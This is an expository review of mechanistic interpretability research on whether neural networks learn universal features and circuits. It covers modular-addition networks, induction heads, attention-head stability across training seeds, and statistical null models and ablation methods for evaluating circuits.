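He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 frequencies and ends with one. The remaining frequency is the one that starts out strongest and whose phases in the neuron's input and output weights are best aligned, because it grows exponentially faster than the others. The seed sets the starting weights and therefore determines which frequency each neuron ends with, which explains much of the variation between seeds.

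All 11 frequencies appeared among the 512 neurons, as expected in a network this wide. If each neuron settled on a frequency independently and with equal probability, the chance of any frequency being absent would be less than one in 10²⁰. Every copy of such a network would contain the same set of features, which satisfies strong universality for features, simply because each copy involves so many random draws. The 3.8 million possible sets matter only for networks that keep a few frequencies.

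The same researchers, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), generalized the result to every finite group in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They prove that each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where the two differ). The proof covers two-layer networks that square their neurons' inputs and train on every possible pair. In that setting, the features that Chughtai and colleagues found follow from the task and the training method. The proof does not show that every network combines its neurons in the same way. It fully explains how the neurons combine only for groups in which order doesn't matter, where the combination works like a majority vote in which the neurons' errors cancel.

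### When "the same algorithm" is an informative claim

Whether these networks are universal depends on the level of description. All networks that add perfectly compute the same function, but those trained from different seeds have different weights. At levels in between, the networks all use representations but often differ in which ones they use and in how their neurons combine. McCracken and colleagues similarly attribute much of the disagreement over universality to comparisons at different levels. But researchers who pick the level after seeing the networks can always find one at which the networks agree.

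The claim that networks solve a task the same way is informative only if it rules out other ways of solving it. A network could memorize all 12,769 sums, or it could place the numbers on a line, add them, and subtract 113 from any total of 113 or more. The method of angles differs from both, so finding it repeatedly is informative. Networks without circular embeddings are the most likely counterexamples.

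Approximate cosets rule out much less. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about approximate cosets holds for any neuron with a sinusoidal response, and their definition even allows a block that contains every number. Their informative finding is that first-layer neurons have sinusoidal responses at all. They fitted a single frequency to each neuron, and the fit was very close across many architectures and training settings. If a neuron's 59 weights for one input were independent draws from a bell curve, the best single frequency would explain only about 14 percent of their variance on average. A stronger control would be to train the same networks on an addition table with shuffled answers, which they could only memorize, and fit the same curves.

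Choosing the level of description in advance also matters. McCracken and colleagues designed their algorithm to cover clocks, pizzas and cosets, so its fit to all three is weak evidence. The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies is better evidence because the networks might not have shown it. The accuracy guarantees of Wu and colleagues set another standard, by which a description gets no credit if it is true of every network but too vague to shorten the calculation.

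The right level also depends on what someone wants to carry over between networks. If a researcher finds five frequencies in one copy of a modulus-113 network, and each copy's frequencies are random, a second copy will share fewer than one of them on average, so deleting those five from the second copy would usually have little effect. The researcher would still know to look for a few frequencies, and could find them quickly with a Fourier transform.

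## Attention heads that recur across language models

Studies of universality in language models usually compare parts, most often attention heads, because nobody can work out almost the whole algorithm of a language model, as researchers can for a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

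### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains the token A followed by B, and later A again: A B … A. B is a good guess for the next token, even if the model has never seen the pair before. Two-layer transformers make this guess with a pair of heads:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from every position to the one just before it. At the position of B, it reads A and adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was A.
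2. At the second A, an induction head in the next layer attends to positions marked as following an A. Here, that is the position of B.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of B.

The second step depends on how heads compute attention weights. A head produces a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, and it gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query. The induction head's query contains the current token, and each key contains the token before the key's position. The circuit can't form in a one-layer model because no earlier head has put information about the preceding token into the stream.

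This circuit's wiring diagram is a single arrow from one attention head to another. Researchers recognized the circuit by what the two heads do, and counting subgraphs would not pick it out.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for connections between attention heads in the model's weights, without running any prompts. In GPT-2 small, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream and computes its keys from another 64-dimensional subspace. They measured the overlap between one head's output subspace and a later head's key subspace by adding the squared cosines of the 64 principal angles between them. Identical subspaces score 64, and two random ones average 64²/768, or about 5.3. In a two-layer model, only two pairs of heads had a large overlap, and each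 consisted of a previous-token head and the strongest induction head.

The previous-token heads of GPT-2 small also overlap with its induction heads. One of these previous-token heads, L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), overlaps strongly with many other heads as well, so it is probably part of other circuits, much as CRP belongs to hundreds of feed-forward loops in *E. coli*.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

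Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers over the course of training. They defined an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the attended token's logit. Because the tokens are random, a model can't do this by memorizing common pairs. The definition doesn't specify how the head produces this behavior, since tracing the weights is much harder in large models.

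"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which it defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. It measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability (e^0.4) at the 500th position as at the 50th.

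Induction heads formed in the same window, and one-layer models acquired neither the heads nor much in-context learning. The models' errors also changed as expected: on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name recurred, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had until then always preceded "Dursley".

The timing could have another explanation. This may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well. To test the connection more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include some of the key before it:

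new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Training sets α for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With this change, an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. This result is better evidence than the timing, although the change would also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token.

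"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The paper has no ablations for its largest models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational, and it comes from only 15 points in training.

Later work confirms that induction heads form early. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text. In most of these models, the heads appeared soon after two billion tokens of training.

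Researchers still dispute how much of in-context learning induction heads explain, as Trott (2025) notes in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Some use the term for the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token, but many use it for the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Heads that repeat earlier text might explain much of the improvement but little of the ability. The existence of induction heads is therefore much better established than their importance in large models.

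### What counts as the same head

A head's number means nothing across models, because the architecture does not distinguish head 3 from head 7 in the same layer. Trott lists five respects in which heads in different models can correspond:

- **Function:** they pass the same functional test, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
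- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Of the criteria for judging two heads alike, Trott considers only function strictly necessary and treats the others as additional evidence. Induction heads do well on function, development, relation and relative position. Trott includes their link to previous-token heads in the definition, but Olsson and colleagues define them purely by behavior, so researchers have to check the link in each model.

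Trott measured how much attention each head pays to the preceding token in nine seeds of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, heads that attend mostly to the preceding token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. The curves of this attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' location was less consistent: in the smallest model, the strongest ones were in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

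The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate highly, and only a few of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000. Each curve also plots the score of whichever head ranks highest at each checkpoint, so it would not show whether one head had replaced another.

### Stable functions, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues found that attention heads take over from one another during training. They tracked models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training and looked for kinds of heads that others had described.

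A successor head makes a language model more likely to predict the next item in an ordered series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Rhys Gould and colleagues described these heads in *Successor Heads* (2023) and found them in GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and several other models.

The other kinds come from the circuit for the John-and-Mary task, which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that John has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to steer attention away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy the name to the output.

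In the Pythia models, name-mover heads appeared after two to eight billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia 160M, head L4H6 became a name mover after four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, L5H9, lost that behavior late in training, just as L11H0 gained it. Performance on the tasks did not fall as these heads changed roles.

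Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia 160M and measured each of its steps at earlier checkpoints. For the last step, for example, they ablated the name movers and the copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of names that have already appeared. They divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could contribute to the step. The ratio was above 70 percent for this step and generally above 50 percent for the others. These ratios stayed stable when heads changed roles, and they were similar in the larger models.

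This is good evidence that a function can persist even when the heads that perform it change. The team selected heads by function at each checkpoint, so the individual heads could change but the kinds of head could not. If the model had switched to another method, the percentages should have dropped. However, the percentages leave up to about half of the effect unexplained at some steps, and Tigges and colleagues ran this test on only one task.

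The circuit in Pythia 160M did not use duplicate-token heads, while those in the larger models did. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name, whereas in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name. Heads that pass the same functional test can therefore have opposite effects on the same task. All the Pythia models share a basic architecture and training text, which could explain much of the agreement between sizes.

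### Neurons with a counterpart in another model

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared individual MLP neurons across independently trained copies of GPT-2. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou et al., 2025) applied the method to five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training.

They recorded each neuron's activity on five million tokens and found the neuron in another copy whose activity correlated with it most. From that correlation, they subtracted the highest one they found after randomly mixing the neurons in the other copy's layers. They called the neuron universal if the difference was more than 0.5. On average, 4.7 percent of neurons qualified a quarter of the way through training and 5.7 percent at three quarters. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. At three quarters, it was 11.3 percent with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4 percent with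 a cutoff of 0.6. These figures are for pairs of models, so the share of neurons with a counterpart in all five copies is probably lower.

More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the later checkpoints. Ablating them changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the other neurons reportedly made very little difference. That is hard to believe, because it would mean about 94 percent of the neurons in the MLP layers do almost nothing. A control that ablated equal numbers of universal and other neurons would be easier to interpret.

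Most neurons have no counterpart by this standard, which is evidence against strong universality for single neurons. It is weaker evidence against shared features, because a model can spread one feature across many neurons, and two models may spread it differently.

### Fifty copies of each model

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested on a much larger scale whether attention heads recur when only the seed changes. They trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of the architectures cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. They trained 50 copies of each of these and five copies of each of the other two, which were versions of GPT-2 small.

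They ran every model on the same 100 prompts. For each prompt, a head h produces a table A_h of attention weights, with one row for each token and one column for each token it can attend to. They compared two heads by treating the tables as long vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The stability of a head is then

S(h) = average over other copies of [ max over h′ of ( average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_h′) ) ]

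where h′ runs through the heads in the same layer of the other copy. A score of 1 means that every other copy has a head with the same attention pattern.

In a model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and no weight decay, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. The early and late layers were generally more stable than the middle ones, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often had theirs in a neighboring layer.

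Some features of the measure make 0.70 hard to interpret. Consider a head that always attends to the preceding token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. For a prompt of T tokens, their cosine is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T)

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. At least part of that fall could come from the measure itself, which drops from 0.68 for 5 tokens to 0.30 for 50 even when the heads being compared behave completely differently.

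Heads in the same layer also resembled one another more in the early and late layers than in the middle. Good matches are easier to find among similar heads, so the dip in the middle may partly reflect greater variety within those layers. The scores also have no chance baseline, and they are based only on where a head attends, not on what it copies from there.

The training runs were also short. Except for the GPT-2 small models, all the models were trained on two billion tokens. Induction heads, the best-known recurring heads, start to form at about that point, so many of these models may not have developed them. The GPT-2 small models were trained on nine billion tokens, and their least stable layer was also near the middle, so short training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

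Weight decay made heads substantially more stable across copies of the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs, and of all the models without MLPs. It made little difference to stability in shallow models with MLPs, and the models predicted about equally well with or without it. Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, although the correlation in eight-layer models ranged from −0.84 to almost zero. Developers usually train large language models with weight decay, so the results without it probably understate how stable heads are in practice.

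They also zeroed out each head of one copy in turn and measured how much the copy's predictions worsened. In later layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones. If this is right, some of the most important heads are the hardest to find again in another copy. The evidence is weak because the correlations within layers were small and noisy, and in many of the models each rests on only eight heads.

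The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads, which might explain how copies with different heads make similar predictions. But Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for the stream, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

A circuit found in a single model may be an accident of that training run. This concern is reasonable for particular heads in the middle layers, but it applies less to the functions of those heads, which two separately trained copies of a model could divide among their heads in different ways.

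### The same task in three different models

Retrained copies of a model share its architecture and training text. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which differ in architecture, training text or both. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with the damage from ablating random heads in the same layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the John-and-Mary task.

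| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The heads with the largest causal effect have a different type of attention pattern in each model. Previous-token heads are essential in Pythia, but the other two models do better without them. This is a more serious problem for universality than different heads doing the same job would be.

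The models have more in common than the ranking suggests. Ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged but cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits, so these heads affect the task in all three models. In Pythia, ablating the name movers alone did not hurt performance, but ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads reduced accuracy to 37.6 percent and put the wrong name slightly ahead. The heads from the GPT-2 circuit therefore still contribute to the task in Pythia, with some redundancy.

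The result for Pythia's name movers seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found them central in the same family of models. But Xu chose the five heads that attend most strongly to Mary relative to John, whereas Tigges and colleagues also required that a head copy what it attends to and that ablating it hurt performance. They also measured shares of the effect separately at each step, so the name movers can dominate the last step even if the model relies heavily on previous-token heads earlier.

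Xu ran the same analysis on three other tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main type of head with the same size of effect. This criterion is too strict to mean much, because it counts effects as different that most people would call similar. In one task, the model reads where two people live, then completes a sentence about one of them. Ablating previous-token heads did the most damage in both OLMo and OLMoE, lowering accuracy by 32 and 38 points respectively.

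In Pythia, ablating the five heads that Xu selected for this task raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt and only secondarily to the cities. An attention pattern doesn't establish what a head does, just as the wiring of a gene circuit doesn't establish the circuit's function.

The same problem affects Xu's results on successor heads. Gould and colleagues defined these heads by their output, the next item in a series, but Xu selected heads that attend strongly to the current item. In Pythia, the top candidate gave 91 percent of its attention to the previous item. In OLMoE, ablating the candidates reduced performance by only 2 points, while ablating the previous-token heads reduced it by 58. OLMoE may still have successor heads that the method missed.

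Xu also reports that GPT-2 small can't do the John-and-Mary task, with 13 percent accuracy and the right name ranked above the wrong one on only 57 percent of prompts. This is odd, because Wang and colleagues found the original circuit in that model. The wording or formatting of the prompts may be responsible, which would be a reason for caution about the other results too.

### Position and shared ancestry

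Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared MLP activity in two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each grammatical construct, such as a loop, Wilam estimated how much of the active circuitry responds to the construct itself rather than to its keyword. The two models' rankings of constructs by this measure correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the construct-specific circuitry was most distinct in layers 6 to 7 of DeepSeek and around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen. Someone who finds a mechanism in one model may therefore have to search for it again in another.

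Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, also use the phrase "universal heads", but for heads that a single model needs for many tasks. They ablated random sets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. Ablating the five most important heads for mathematics in Qwen 2.5 7B lowered accuracy on a set of school math problems by about 60 points and barely affected general language tests. A few heads, however, mattered for nearly every task. Without head L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B lost 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general tests, and often repeated itself.

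Bair and colleagues found such heads in all three Llama models they tested and in two of the three Qwen models, always in the first two layers. The heads' position and broad importance are similar across these models, but the researchers did not test whether the heads do the same thing in each one.

The three universal heads of Llama 3.1 8B (L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31) have the same layer and head numbers as three of the four in Llama 3.2 1B. Both models have 32 heads per layer, so if the smaller model's four universal heads were placed at random in its first two layers, the chance of including those three positions would be about 1 in 10,000. The match probably reflects common ancestry, because Meta made the 1B model by pruning the 8B one. Independent training should not produce such a match, since head numbers are arbitrary.

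## Chance, shared causes and non-unique circuits in language models

The matching head numbers in the two Llama models are persuasive because the probability of such a match by chance is easy to calculate. Most reports that a kind of head recurs across models give no such probability, and it can be surprisingly high. Suppose a random head passes the test for some kind of attention head 1 percent of the time. Pythia 160M has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. If the heads are independent, the probability that at least one of them passes is

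1 − 0.99^144 ≈ 0.76

The probability that a model has at least one head that passes by chance rises with the number of heads. It is 38 percent for Pythia 70M, which has 48 heads, and 98 percent for Pythia 410M, which has 384. The chance that all four Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B have such a head is 53 percent. A researcher could therefore report that every model above a certain size has the head, even though the pattern could be due to chance.

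One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false detection among 144 heads below 5 percent, a random head should pass only about once in 2,900 tries. Another is to count the heads that pass and compare the total with the number expected by chance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found 25 heads in Pythia 1.4B with the attention pattern of an induction head, whereas a chance pass rate of 1 percent would give about four. The real chance pass rate has to be measured, for example on the heads of an untrained model. Picking the five heads that score highest on a test, as Xu did, avoids the threshold but can't show that a kind of head exists, because five heads will rank highest in any model.

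### Random circuits as a null model

A circuit contains many components, so the natural comparison is with random sets of components. As with network motifs, the result depends on how researchers generate the random sets.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, were early to treat this as a formal statistical problem. They tested six circuits that researchers were using as benchmarks at the time. Two were synthetic circuits in transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models no larger than GPT-2 small: the induction circuit, the circuit for the John-and-Mary task, one for choosing a year later than a given year, and one for completing a Python function's documentation.

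Three of the tests were deliberately strict. They required that the circuit do the task as well as the whole model, that the model lose all ability at the task without the circuit, and that the circuit have no unnecessary connections. The synthetic circuits passed all three. The induction circuit passed the second and third, the Python circuit passed only the third, and the year and John-and-Mary circuits passed none. The year circuit could lose about half of its connections, and the John-and-Mary circuit about a fifth, with little effect on how well they matched the model.

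A circuit passes either of the first two tests if the test detects no difference, so almost any circuit would pass if there were too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones built from random paths between the model's input and output. To pass, a circuit had to match the model's behavior significantly more often than 90 percent of random circuits would, which in practice means beating at least 96 of the 100. The John-and-Mary and year circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 percent of the model's connections. This is less demanding than it sounds, because if a task needs 50 particular connections, a random circuit that includes each with a probability of 0.9 will include all 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time.

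Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python circuit no longer passed this test. For two tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, but only when "removing" meant substituting activations from an altered prompt rather than setting them to zero. Shi and colleagues concluded that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are "far from being random subnetworks".

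Almost any circuit looks good against a weaker null model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each circuit they extracted outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of connections, but those sets did not have to link the input to the output. Their circuits in Pythia 1.4B contain about 2.8 percent of the connections. A random set of that size would contain a particular path of three connections with probability 0.028³, or about one in 45,000. Most random sets can therefore do nothing, and outperforming them shows little more than that the circuit connects the input to the output.

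*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, software that automatically calculates a Z-score comparing each circuit with random circuits of the same size. This Z-score can mislead, as it can for very rare motifs. If nearly all the random circuits score close to zero, even a mediocre circuit can have a very large Z-score.

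### What ablation adds to a count

Interpretability researchers can answer much of the criticism of motifs because they can test a component's function directly. Alon's group inferred function from abundance and had to test each system separately in living cells. Researchers who study a language model can switch off any component, rerun the model on thousands of prompts, and compare the results with those of an otherwise identical model. If performance collapses, the component mattered, regardless of how common its wiring is in the null model. In 2004, critics built networks to show that motifs can arise without selection, but those networks are not evidence against this kind of result.

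Ablation still needs a comparison, because removing any large part of a model will probably do some damage. Li and Subramani compared removing each task's circuit with removing the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside the circuit. Removing the circuit did clearly more damage in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, Boolean logic, the same components appeared consistently from one example to the next, but removing them did little more damage than removing random ones.

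With one of the methods, however, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own circuit, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits therefore matter, but mostly not specifically for the tasks they are named after. Addition was partly an exception. The components in its circuit but not in the paired circuit accounted for 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

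The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (components in both circuits divided by components in either), while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

The overlap of 0.56 is also less impressive than it seems, because the method strongly favors MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90 percent of a typical circuit, yet Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of them among its 234 components. Two circuits that each contained 22 of the 26, picked at random, would share 22²/26, or about 18.6, on average, which gives an overlap of about 0.73. MLP blocks have the same effect as hubs in a gene network, and a null model that doesn't account for them will make unrelated circuits look alike.

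Li and Subramani suggest that shared components could be a strength of the models rather than a failure of the method. Models may learn general operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt, and use them for many tasks. In that case the shared components are worth studying, but they should not be called the circuit for any one task.

Ablation can also mislead about what a component contributes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave the small model Qwen3 0.6B ten two-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each question. Setting those 12 to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The selected neurons also had a similar effect on ten new questions, so the circuit experiment was successful by the usual standards.

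Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions, and the model's answers barely changed. The neurons were nearly constant, with a typical value of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the model depends on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. A random-neuron control cannot detect this problem, because random neurons don't matter to the answer. Detecting it requires replacing the neurons' values with those from other questions of the same kind.

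In a second experiment, the neurons did carry more specific information. Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the model has to think of Simba to answer "Scar". Yavuz then took values from the simpler question whose answer is Simba and inserted them into 12 selected neurons. Insertions of this kind made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models. Inserting values into random neurons never had this effect. Values from an unrelated question also reduced the correct answer's lead considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

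Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In many cases, one to four neurons were enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough. This happened more often when the model was unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "unsure" after seeing some of the results.

### Interpretable features in untrained models

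To find out what training contributed, researchers need to compare a trained model with an untrained one, because comparisons with random parts of the trained model cannot show this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

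The features come from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features out of many thousands. A language model is used to measure how interpretable each feature is. It writes a description of the feature from examples of text on which the feature is active. It then gets new examples with some words marked, and has to judge from the description whether the feature is active on those words. If it can do this reliably, the description is good and the feature counts as interpretable.

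Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on the trained models and on several random versions. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and in one of these they also replaced the token embeddings. A third version was the model before training. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of the random versions scored about as well as those of the trained model. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

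This design helps to separate the possible causes of an interpretable feature. The random versions have the same architecture and text but no training, and they still produce high scores. In the control, words no longer have consistent embeddings, and the scores collapse. The random versions probably score well because language already has a sparse structure, since any particular word is rare, and a random network largely preserves that structure. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, and a network can produce it without learning.

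However, the features of trained and random models differ in a way that the interpretability score does not detect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things, but this did not happen in the random versions.

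If two language models share thousands of interpretable features, many of the matches may be detectors for single words, which two untrained models reading the same text would also share. Researchers who claim that features are universal should therefore report how much more two trained models have in common than two untrained ones. This comparison would serve the same purpose for features as the comparison with randomized networks does for motifs.

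### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Unrelated circuits can look alike by chance. A circuit search can also return several different circuits for a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. A Pythia model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and it has to produce the target. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition.

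The circuit search used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set amount. Running it on five Pythia models, with five conditions per model and three fresh sets of prompts per condition, gave 75 circuits.

In all five models, two circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than two from different bands. In the four larger models, rare words produced larger circuits. In Pythia 1.4B, only 15 percent of the connections that appeared in any circuit appeared in all five conditions. Someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

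To test that conclusion, the researchers started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found in only one band. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent of the gain on the band where ACDC had found the connections. These connections help with copying in general, so their presence in one circuit and absence from another is weak evidence about the mechanism.

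A shared core accounts for nearly all of the circuits' performance only if "shared" is defined fairly loosely. Connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99 percent of performance in every model above 70M parameters, but those that appear in all five recover 67 percent in Pythia 160M and only 14 percent in Pythia 1.4B.

Repeating the search within a single band produced almost as much variation as changing the band. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same kind of words. Yet a circuit from one run worked as well on the other runs' prompts as on its own. A difference between the circuits found in two models, such as two retrained copies, therefore means little until researchers know how much repeated searches of the same model differ.

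The method used to test a circuit can hide all of this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes any of them. In Pythia 1.4B, this practice raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

A failure to find specialization is informative only if the method can detect it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed in six of them that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. When the researchers ran the same analysis on those six, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Connections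 specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

The negative result for the copying task is convincing evidence that any specialization is small, but weaker evidence that there is none. Connections from a band did slightly better on that band in all five models, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The difference disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation also reduced the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, so any difference would have been hard to detect. A second task, choosing between "is" and "are", gave similar results for transfer but not for circuit size. All the models come from one family, and the method does not distinguish where in the prompt the model uses a connection.

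Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the connections found in only one band as spandrels, a term from biology that critics of motifs had used for by-products of genome growth. Here, the spandrels are by-products of the search algorithm, which has to choose among several routes that work about equally well.

The other idea is degeneracy, the biological term for different structures that perform the same function. The results show that the search is unstable and that several different subgraphs are good enough. They are consistent with the model containing independent routes that could each do the job alone, but they don't establish this, which would require ablating several of the circuits separately and together.

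A search can be made more stable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run any circuit-finding algorithm many times, each time on a random part of the examples, and keep a component only if it appears in a large enough share of the runs. Let p be the probability of leaving out each example and τ the share of runs required. The resulting decisions provably stay the same, with high statistical confidence, if someone changes up to r examples, where

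r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A run is unaffected by r changed examples if it leaves all of them out, which has probability p^r when each example is left out with probability p. If p and τ are both 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes, but each run uses only a tenth of the examples. The method produced smaller circuits that worked as well or better, though a different search algorithm could find a different circuit that is just as stable.

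### Several correct explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better search would reveal a single true circuit. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate circuit.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It can also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These methods have different intermediate steps, so in principle an experiment on the network's internal activity should reveal which one it uses.

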